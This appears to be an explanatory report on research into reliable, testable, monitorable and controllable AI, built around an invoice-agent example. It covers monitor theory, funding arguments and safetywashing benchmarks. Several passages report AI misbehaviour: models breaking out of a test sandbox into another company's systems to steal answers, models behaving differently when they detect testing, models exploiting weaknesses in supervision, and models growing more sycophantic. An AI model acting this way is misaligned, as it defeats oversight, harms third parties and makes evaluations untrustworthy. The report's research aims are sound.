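# Research priorities for reliable, testable, monitorable and controllable AI

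## What do reliable, testable, monitorable and controllable mean, and how do they differ from capable?

General-purpose AI is software that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating a contract or writing a program. Much of the research on it aims to make it more capable. Other research aims to build systems whose behaviour people can predict before they use them, watch while they run, and correct when something goes wrong. Researchers often describe such systems as reliable, testable, monitorable and controllable. Engineers used most of these words long before language models existed, and the older meanings explain much of what researchers now want from AI.

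### Models, agents and scores

Developers train a general-purpose AI model instead of writing the rules by which it answers questions, as programmers do for ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. An algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by giving it worked examples, rewarding outputs that people prefer, or rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. They then test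 the model and train it further until they are satisfied with the results.

Developers then build the model into a system, with an interface, filters and access to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps with little human involvement. Developers turn a model into an agent largely by adding "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan, use tools and act on the results.

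An AI agent that handles a company's invoices might read incoming mail, match each invoice to a purchase order, book it, schedule the payment and answer suppliers' questions about payment. If this agent makes a mistake, the money may be in the wrong account before anyone notices, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's mistake can still decide not to believe it.

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system, and a benchmark is a standardised, scored one. Such an agent is usually judged by its benchmark score, which is normally the share of tasks it completed. Suppose two invoice agents both score 90 per cent. One gets every Polish invoice wrong and all the others right, and a tenth of the invoices are in Polish. The other has a one-in-ten chance of error on any invoice. The company can send the Polish invoices to a clerk, but with the second agent it has to check every invoice. *Towards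 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such agents, and that it also counts a harmless formatting slip the same as a deleted file.

A test score is also a weaker guide to real performance if the test tasks are simpler than the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A test's validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure.

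The scores still reflect some real capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, found that leading systems performed at or above expert level on standard professional and scientific tests but failed at some basic tasks. Progress since then has been fast. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

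### Capability and the four properties

The table defines each term for the rest of this report and gives an example of an invoice agent that has that property but more or less lacks the others.

| Word | Meaning | An invoice agent with this and little else |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do at its best on a given kind of task | Untangles a disputed invoice in three currencies faster than any accountant, then pays the same invoice twice the next day. It behaves differently in trials than in use, keeps no log, and sends money that nobody can recall. |
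| Reliability | How consistently a system does what it should across repeated tries, varied inputs and changed conditions | Handles simple invoices and nothing harder, without error, for years. Its behaviour depends on memories that build up in use, so no trial could have shown this beforehand. It has no log and no off switch. |
| Testability | How far tests of feasible size can reveal how a system will behave in use | Botches a third of ordinary invoices, and a trial with 500 of them gives that rate almost exactly. Once in use it leaves no record, and its payments are final. |
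| Monitorability | How far an observer can detect from available signals, while a system runs, that it is misbehaving | Writes every payment and the reason for it to a live log, where a clerk spots the many wrong ones at once. Trials gave no hint of them, and nobody can stop them. |
| Controllability | How far authorised people can stop, correct, limit or undo what a system does | Holds payments for a day, and a manager can cancel any batch. But the queue shows only batch totals, so nobody knows which batch to cancel. Errors are frequent, and trials did not predict them. |

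Capability describes what a system can do at its best, so an agent can be capable of a task it usually fails. If an agent resolves a certain kind of disputed invoice three times in ten, then in ten independent tries at one such invoice, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The chance that all ten tries succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The first figure helps show whether AI *can* resolve such disputes, but a company's finance director would have more use for the second, because it measures how consistently the agent succeeds.

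Reliability and testability are also easy to confuse. Reliability is a fact about the system, while testability concerns what people can find out about it before they depend on it. The agent in the table that works without error for years is reliable, but nobody had grounds for trusting it on its first day.

A system can also be monitorable without being controllable, or the reverse, but each property loses most of its value without the other. For example, the ability to undo a system's actions is of little use to someone who doesn't know which ones to undo.

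All of these properties are matters of degree, and other researchers divide them up differently. Rabanser and colleagues, who take their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, define reliability more broadly than the table does. Besides consistent behaviour under repetition and disturbance, they include whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results and how much harm its failures do. They maintain that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, and that making a system more capable does not automatically make it more reliable.

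### Testability as engineers first defined it

*Testability of Software Components* (Freedman, 1991) identifies two properties that make a program easy to test: observability and controllability. Freedman took both from the theory of dynamical systems, and hardware engineers were already using them to assess components. Software testing research in the early 1990s concentrated instead on choosing good test inputs and mostly assumed that the program itself was easy to test.

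Freedman calls a program observable if its output depends only on its known inputs. Formally, for a program F and inputs A and B, F(A) ≠ F(B) implies A ≠ B. His example of a failure is a function that multiplies its input by a number stored elsewhere in the program. Given 3, it returns 0 when the stored number is 0, and 6 after something else changes the stored number to 2. A tester who does not know about the stored number sees the same test produce two results and cannot interpret either.

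Controllability, again in Freedman's sense, means that every output the program's declaration allows can be produced by some input. Suppose a function returns the remainder after division by 3, but its declaration allows any whole number from zero up. The function is not controllable, because a tester who looks for an input that yields 7, for example, will never find one.

Freedman called a program "domain testable" if it meets both conditions, and he showed how to repair one that does not. The programmer can turn the stored number into an explicit input, or narrow the declared outputs to 0, 1 and 2. In an experiment he reported, a program built from a domain-testable specification took less time to build and test than a similar program built without one. He also warned that after these repairs, the component tested may no longer be the component that goes into use.

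The invoice agent fails both conditions badly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to different bookings. The agent's behaviour also depends on inputs that no tester would think to list, such as notes it saved last month or a web page it happened to open. Its permitted outputs include any text and any payment, and nobody knows which input, if any, would produce the payment that the company most fears. A tester can switch off the randomness and wipe the memory, but this has the drawback Freedman described, because the company will be running a different system from the one tested. With some recent models, the test itself is another hidden input, because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can change how they behave.

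Briand (2005) quotes two later definitions of testability. The engineering body IEEE defines it as how far a system helps people to set test criteria and run the tests, and the standards body ISO defines it by the effort that validation takes. Both concern how easy a system is to test. For AI, the more pressing question is what a feasible amount of testing can reveal, so the table defines testability in those terms.

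"Controllability" is the term most likely to confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures, because it has a different meaning in each. In software testing, it means how easily testers can supply inputs and bring about the behaviour they want, as TU Delft's university course *Automated Software Testing* explains. In the table, it means the power that authorised people have over a system in use. An agent could respond perfectly to every test input and still have no off switch.

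### What a monitor can and cannot settle

Testing ends when a system goes into use, and somebody then has to watch it. Runtime verification, a field of computer science, studies monitors, which are programs that check a system's actions against a formal rule as they happen. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, credits Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks (2006) with the first formal answer to the question of which rules a monitor can handle. The question is difficult because a rule may cover everything a system will ever do, while the monitor has only the record so far.

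Suppose the invoice agent has two rules: never send data outside the company, and eventually answer every request. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the record up to that moment already shows that it broke the first rule, and nothing it does later can change that. But if a supplier asked a question in March and has heard nothing by September, the agent has not broken the second rule, because it may still answer in October. A monitor can never confirm that the agent has kept the second rule either, because the agent may never answer the next request.

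Call a finite record *u* bad if every possible continuation of it breaks the rule, and good if every continuation satisfies it. A rule is monitorable if every finite record *u* has some finite continuation *v* that makes *uv* good or bad. The data rule is monitorable because, whatever has happened so far, a single forbidden email makes the record bad. The reply rule is not, because after any *uv* the agent might answer every request or might leave one open forever. Computer scientists call rules like the data rule safety properties. Most textbook examples of the other kind, liveness properties, are not monitorable for the same reason as the reply rule.

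Even for the data rule, the monitor can report a breach but can never report that the agent has complied once and for all. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) prove in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that some such gap is unavoidable. A monitor could give a correct and final verdict on every record, long or short, only if every record satisfied the rule or none did. This is because it would have to judge the empty record, before the agent had done anything, and that final verdict would cover everything the agent did afterwards.

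In practice, a company that wants to monitor promptness needs to set a deadline. "Answer every request within thirty days" is a safety property because, if a request is still unanswered on day thirty-one, the breach is visible in the record.

Even in this rigorous field, Aceto and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of monitorability. For example, the rule "failure never occurs and success eventually comes" is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because a monitor would always detect a failure. Stricter definitions classify it as unmonitorable, because a monitor could not detect that success will never come. Aceto and colleagues treat monitorability as a spectrum, with more rules qualifying when less is required of the monitor.

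In runtime verification, "monitorable" describes a rule, but AI researchers use the term differently. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition by Guan and colleagues in which monitorability is a monitor's ability to predict accurately a chosen property of an agent's actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) ties the term to one signal, the chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes while working towards an answer. The table's definition allows any signal.

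This looser usage suits AI, where nobody has a formal rule for "suspicious" and the monitor has to make an informed guess. But the older theory still applies, so no monitor can determine from a finite record whether the reply rule holds. The data rule is easy to monitor only if the monitor reads the records where a breach would appear. For example, an agent that copies a customer's address into the reference line of a payment has sent data outside the company, and a monitor that reads only emails will miss it.

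### From specification to verification

Testing and monitoring both require someone to state what the system should do. Systems engineers have a series of steps for this. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of AI safety research priorities from an international meeting in Singapore, borrows those steps.

The chain begins with a specification, which defines how the system should behave. For the invoice agent, it might be "pay every invoice that matches an open purchase order". Validation then checks whether the specification meets the needs of the people it is for. This one fails because an agent that met it would still pay a fraudster who copied a real order number onto an invoice with a new bank account. Design and implementation come next, and for a general-purpose model they include the choice of data, the training and the surrounding software. Verification comes last and provides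 evidence or proof that the system meets its specification. An agent that pays an invoice with no matching order fails verification, even if the specification is good.

The chain is harder to follow for a trained model than for hand-written software. Examples and rewards shape the model, and they represent the specification imperfectly. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions because its developers train it to say things users approve of. Verification is also harder, because there is no line of code where engineers can check the rule about purchase orders.

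Assurance is the whole process of establishing that a system performs as intended. It may produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low in a stated use. The *Singapore Consensus* also uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. This section treats monitoring and intervention as separate, as in the table's invoice agent examples. The *Singapore Consensus* claims no special authority for its vocabulary, because researchers use many definitions that do not match.

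Every link in the chain can fail, so engineers use defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection arranged so that one can catch what another misses. The *Singapore Consensus* uses this approach to sort its research topics into assessing risks, building systems well, and controlling them once they are in use. For the invoice agent, the layers might be a test before release, an automatic check on each payment, and a clerk who reviews the day's list. If each layer misses one bad payment in ten and the misses are independent, one bad payment in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same payments, one in ten still gets through, and two of the layers add no protection. That could happen if the automatic check runs on the same model as the agent and the clerk relies on a summary written by that model.

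## Why invest in these properties instead of waiting for capability to bring them?

A cheap option for a company whose invoice agent makes too many mistakes is to wait for the next model. General-purpose AI improves month by month, and a better model may book the Polish invoices correctly even if nobody has studied why the old one failed. If capability brought the other four properties with it, separate research on them would waste money. People who want to fund that research offer several arguments, but not all of them support the same spending.

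### What more capable models bring by themselves

Some evidence supports waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose systems were, on the whole, becoming more reliable, secure and trustworthy. Within a year, agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a human programmer under ten minutes to reliably completing ones that take about half an hour, and they have since progressed to much longer tasks.

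Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) that more computing power would advance capability but not solve most safety problems. They conceded that some aspects of robustness, meaning steady behaviour in unfamiliar situations, improve as models grow, but others stay the same or get worse. Larger models are also harder to interpret, and more capable ones are better at exploiting weaknesses in tests and supervision.

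Progress since then has supported the optimists on routine tasks, but the worry about tests and supervision has held up better. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test. A weaker model would have failed the test without cheating. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

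Waiting for more capable models is a reasonable plan for reliability on common tasks, but a poor one for testability, monitorability and controllability. A more capable AI agent that makes payments may make fewer wrong ones, but someone still has to build the log that records its payments and the delay that lets a manager cancel the wrong ones.

### Pace, and the cost of slowing down

Research might still keep up without special effort, but the second edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says it is falling behind, with capability, deployment and revenue rising faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks. It reports that revenue from frontier (most advanced) models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year.

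Revenue is weak evidence that capability is growing faster than knowledge about risk, because it measures sales, and the two kinds of growth have no common unit. Test results are better evidence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that some developers' evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse in cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a model failed such a test, the developer could rule out a high risk. Once models pass, the developer has to find out how much they would help an attacker and whether the safeguards would hold, which is much harder.

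The pace argument also assumes that money would speed up the research. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues are cautious about this because some problems may need breakthroughs, and nobody knows whether these will come in time. They are hopeful mainly because few people have tried. By one estimate, only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety.

The alternative is to slow capability down, but delay has drawbacks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The company faces step risk, which comes with each advance in capability, however slowly the company makes it, and state risk, which builds up month by month at a given level of capability because an AI system in use has repeated chances to cause harm. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months,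 so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Customers also wait longer for better systems. The benefit is that safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before each advance, so in this model a slowdown has only drawbacks if nobody does safety research during it.

### Who would pay, and who would buy

If a developer spends a year working out how to predict which invoices an agent will get wrong and then publishes the method, every rival can use it without having paid for the research. Economists call such knowledge a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it.

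Harm from an AI system also often falls on people who neither built nor bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose likeness someone uses in AI-generated intimate images. It adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure on the leading companies, which increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, though none can risk slowing down alone.

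Sharing can still be in a company's interest, however. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. It calls this kind of research an area of mutual interest, because rivals can share it without losing much competitive advantage and an accident at one company can damage them all. This explains why companies might share results they already have, but not who would pay for the research. Public or pooled money could help with that.

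A more commercial argument is that unreliable agents do not sell. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call concerns about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags in high-stakes uses partly because complex models are hard to test. They cite an older example from medicine, a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did far worse in hospitals than in internal tests.

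How much adoption these concerns prevent is uncertain. The claim about agents is a judgement by a group that includes employees of companies that sell agents. An independent survey of organisations that considered agents and rejected them would be better evidence. Adoption has still been fast. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and companies deployed many more agents in 2025 than before.

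The adoption argument is also in tension with the public-good argument. If buyers refuse unreliable agents, developers lose sales and have a strong reason to fix the problem with their own money. Both arguments can hold if they apply to different faults. A company will notice within weeks if its agent books invoices wrongly, but it cannot tell before buying whether the agent will email the customer list to a stranger once in a hundred thousand tasks. Developers earn little by fixing faults that buyers cannot check for. Public money would therefore do the most good by helping buyers check for these faults, which depends mainly on testability.

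### The evidence dilemma

Governments also have to make decisions about AI before its risks are well understood, because AI changes quickly and evidence about those risks arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Rules based on computing power show the danger of acting early. Some governments decide which developers must take extra precautions based on how much computation was used to train a model. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a threshold on training computation does not count.

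If a test could reliably show what a model can do, a rule could refer to the capability itself, and a government would have less reason to wait. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose rules of this kind, with strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. These rules depend on detecting when AI has reached a milestone. They acknowledge that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so decisions need large safety margins. Better tests would allow smaller margins, which would also benefit developers.

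Measurement cannot determine how much risk a government should accept, and "more research first" is a familiar excuse for doing nothing. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues believe that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. This is easy to accept for research, because an unneeded test wastes only money, but harder to accept for binding rules, because a bad rule can be difficult to repeal.

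### Timing and order

Some decisions cannot wait for better evidence because nobody can reverse them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the connection strengths set in training, cannot recall the copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. This filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who sees the need for it only after release cannot apply it to that model.

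Other choices are reversible but become harder to reverse over time. When many businesses depend on a few models, correcting a fault disrupts all those businesses. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want developers to keep models' chain of thought honest and readable. If the industry moved to models that reason in a form people cannot follow, companies that monitor agents by reading their reasoning would have to give up either the new models or that method of monitoring.

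Another reason to start early, in Gan's model, is that safety knowledge reduces every later risk. In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI if the company develops at full speed over 18 months. Diverting computing power from customers to extra safety research, concentrated early, lowers this to 51 per cent, and customers lose about 2.1 months' worth of service. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. These figures rest on assumed risks and an assumed return on research, so they are no guide to the real probability of disaster. The advantage of early research depends less on the exact numbers, but it requires findings that still apply to later models, and work on the quirks of one model may be worthless two years later.

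In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader argument about the order in which technologies are developed, which he called differential technological development. He thought society probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but can influence which technologies come first. He therefore argued that society should delay dangerous technologies and hasten those that protect against them, for example by developing vaccines and sensors before new biological weapons arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into advice for funders and governments in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make another technology safer, those that defend against its effects, and safer substitutes for it. For the invoice agent, these might be a check on each payment, fraud detection at the bank, and an ordinary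 program that matches invoices by fixed rules.

The principle works only if funders can tell in advance which research is protective, and if that research does not also hasten the danger. The second condition is hard to meet in AI, because work that makes agents more reliable also makes them more useful. Gan finds that committing a fixed share to safety research before knowing how well it works does little harm, unless the research also advances capability.

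### How large a share?

The case for spending more does not determine how much more to spend. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their broad list of topics includes reducing bias and defending society against misuse, as well as interpreting and testing models. They justify the figure by the size of the stakes and describe it as comparable to funding for capabilities, but they give no calculation. Other proposals are based on computing power instead of budgets. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The AI Futures Project has since proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers.

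In principle, the right share is the point at which moving another pound from capability to safety would lose as much as it gains. To find it, one would need to know how much risk there is and how much of it the money would remove. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works through a related problem for a whole economy. If *s* is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk of extinction, the best choice satisfies

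*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. If *η* is 0.01 and *δ* is 1 per cent, which Jones considers cautious values, the right-hand side is 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

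This counts only people alive today. In Jones's fuller model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP at the central values and 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. It can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The answer depends heavily on how effective the spending would be, which nobody has measured. The result also covers every kind of protection and is a share of national income, so it cannot be converted into a share of research budgets.

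*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety. Economists disagree more about whether the benefits of AI justify the danger. In the paper's central case, transformative AI is worth developing only if a one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. Jones found in earlier work that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. The most serious objection to delay is that some people would die waiting for cures.

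One-third is close to a well-known limit in computer security, but only by coincidence. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to AI agents. If a company expects its invoice agent to lose £100,000 a year, the limit is about £37,000, whatever the developer's research budget is.

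The effect on the speed of capability research is easier to estimate. Gan's reference company uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. If safety took a third of the computing power used for research, its share of the company's total would more than triple, to about 18 per cent, and capability's would fall to about 37 per cent. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its computing power, so it would slow by about 14 per cent (√(36.7/50) ≈ 0.86). One-third is thus a defensible target for negotiation, but the evidence for raising safety's share above today's level is much stronger than the evidence for that number.

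### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement eventually signed by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society may need the option to "buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

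The statement's only request is for the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not call for a slowdown now, and it names no research projects.

An agreement on pace would require at least a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research, and a way to check that rivals are complying. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list both among their priorities, including hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Gan cites research showing that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell whether the training serves safety or capability.

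The signatories had different reasons for signing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one from Google DeepMind who said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. He also quotes a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who welcomed the admission that society might need time but thought security measures would be futile against a superintelligence that improves itself. If Soares is right, the tools would mainly help people avoid building such a system. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed but warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, without waiting for governments.

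### If institutions set the pace

Most of these arguments assume that danger grows about as fast as capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt this. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to treating it as the main protection. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want a range of defences. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

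Their point is persuasive for hospitals and courts, where an AI system needs permission before it can do much, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who don't ask for any. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, and the people who repair that software cannot work ten times faster at short notice. AI research may be another exception, because a developer can automate its own laboratory without waiting for the rest of society. However, when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the experiment as models improve.

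None of this is an argument for waiting. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote the paper on agent reliability with Rabanser and colleagues, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes as a response to reliability lagging behind accuracy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues have made resilience a research area of its own. The remaining dispute is over how to divide the money between improving the models and strengthening the banks, hospitals and software teams that have to cope when a model fails.

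## Can this research be told apart from capability research?

A promise to spend a third of a research budget on safety means little unless someone can tell which projects count. A developer could keep the promise by relabelling the team already improving its invoice agent's accuracy as safety research. This is easy because much of this research is dual-use, meaning it makes systems both safer and more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method used for commercial chatbots.

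### How a safety method became a product

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is rewarded for answers that the second rates highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explains why he began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He wanted AI systems to learn from people's judgements because he thought this was simpler than specifying human values formally. He expected the basic method to work less well for more capable systems, because people would struggle to evaluate their actions. But most researchers then thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in the harder problems that would come later. Christiano therefore wanted to get the simple version working first.

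It worked better than he needed it to. OpenAI's researchers finished a first version for language models in 2019 and improved it until it seemed ready for production. Their colleagues then built it into products, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022, relied on it.

People disagree about how much RLHF sped up capability. In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well, and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved so badly that it looked commercially unviable. Microsoft had apparently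 trained it without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess.

Nobody can find out who was right by observing how 2022 would have gone without RLHF. But both sides were arguing about what effects the research had and whether someone else would have done it, and neither question depends on the researchers' good intentions.

### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure how closely safety benchmark scores track capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

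They began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. The results form a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weights *w* that spread the models out as much as possible. The capability score of model *i* is the weighted sum of its results:

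score*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ* *Bᵢⱼ*

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the table, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

They then collected the same models' results on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82.

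| What a higher score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long passages correctly (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
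| Keeps to its rules under hostile prompts | RuLES Red Team | 0.16 |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat its safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. They also tracked the amount of computation used in training, so a developer could raise many "safety" scores just by training a larger model. The negative correlation for WMDP is almost automatic, because models score lower on it if they have a certain kind of knowledge. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more interesting, because it means the more capable models flattered their users more.

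Benchmarks with similar aims could differ widely in how their scores correlated with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that the accompanying text answers and others that it leaves open. Scores on the open questions correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the answerable ones at 0.77. BBQ includes the answerable questions for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric.

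### Reading the correlations

If a benchmark tracks capability closely, the next generation of models will probably score higher on it without any special effort. A higher score is then poor evidence that a developer did anything extra for safety. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that making models larger will not fix.

This advice goes too far if it means leaving every such problem alone. A correlation between rankings doesn't measure how good the best model is. Suppose the weakest model gets one invoice in a hundred wrong, the strongest gets one in a thousand wrong, and the rest fall in order between them. The correlation is perfect, but a company that processes a million invoices a year with the strongest model still gets a thousand wrong. Better models may eventually fix this, but research that fixes it five years sooner could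 be well worth funding.

A low correlation proves even less, because a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a related flaw in R-Judge, a real benchmark in which models judge whether a recorded run by an AI agent was unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

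The number of models also affects how much a correlation can show. With 26 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings will fall between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 95 per cent of cases, so the −0.31 for jailbreaks is compatible with no relationship at all. The true uncertainty is larger, because eight of the 26 models came from one family, Qwen-1.5. The correlations around 0.8 are too strong to be chance results of this kind. Among their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless agent runs and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

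Their study mostly supports the earlier one. They tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 and measured capability with two knowledge tests. One was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues had examined GPQA as a benchmark for supervising stronger models and found that it had a 0.78 correlation with capability. In the later study, capability correlated with success at customer-service tasks (0.60) but not consistently with safety. Its correlation was 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, though the second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models.

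How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe runs correlated with one of the knowledge tests at 0.71, but the share of harmless runs that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who made them. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety, though the study cannot establish the cause.

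### Tests for choosing projects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a test for individual projects in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, two years before they co-wrote *Safetywashing* with others. They want researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety goal and how much it improves general capability. They call the second effect a capabilities externality. A project passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability, though a more cautious researcher would look for one that leaves capability roughly unchanged.

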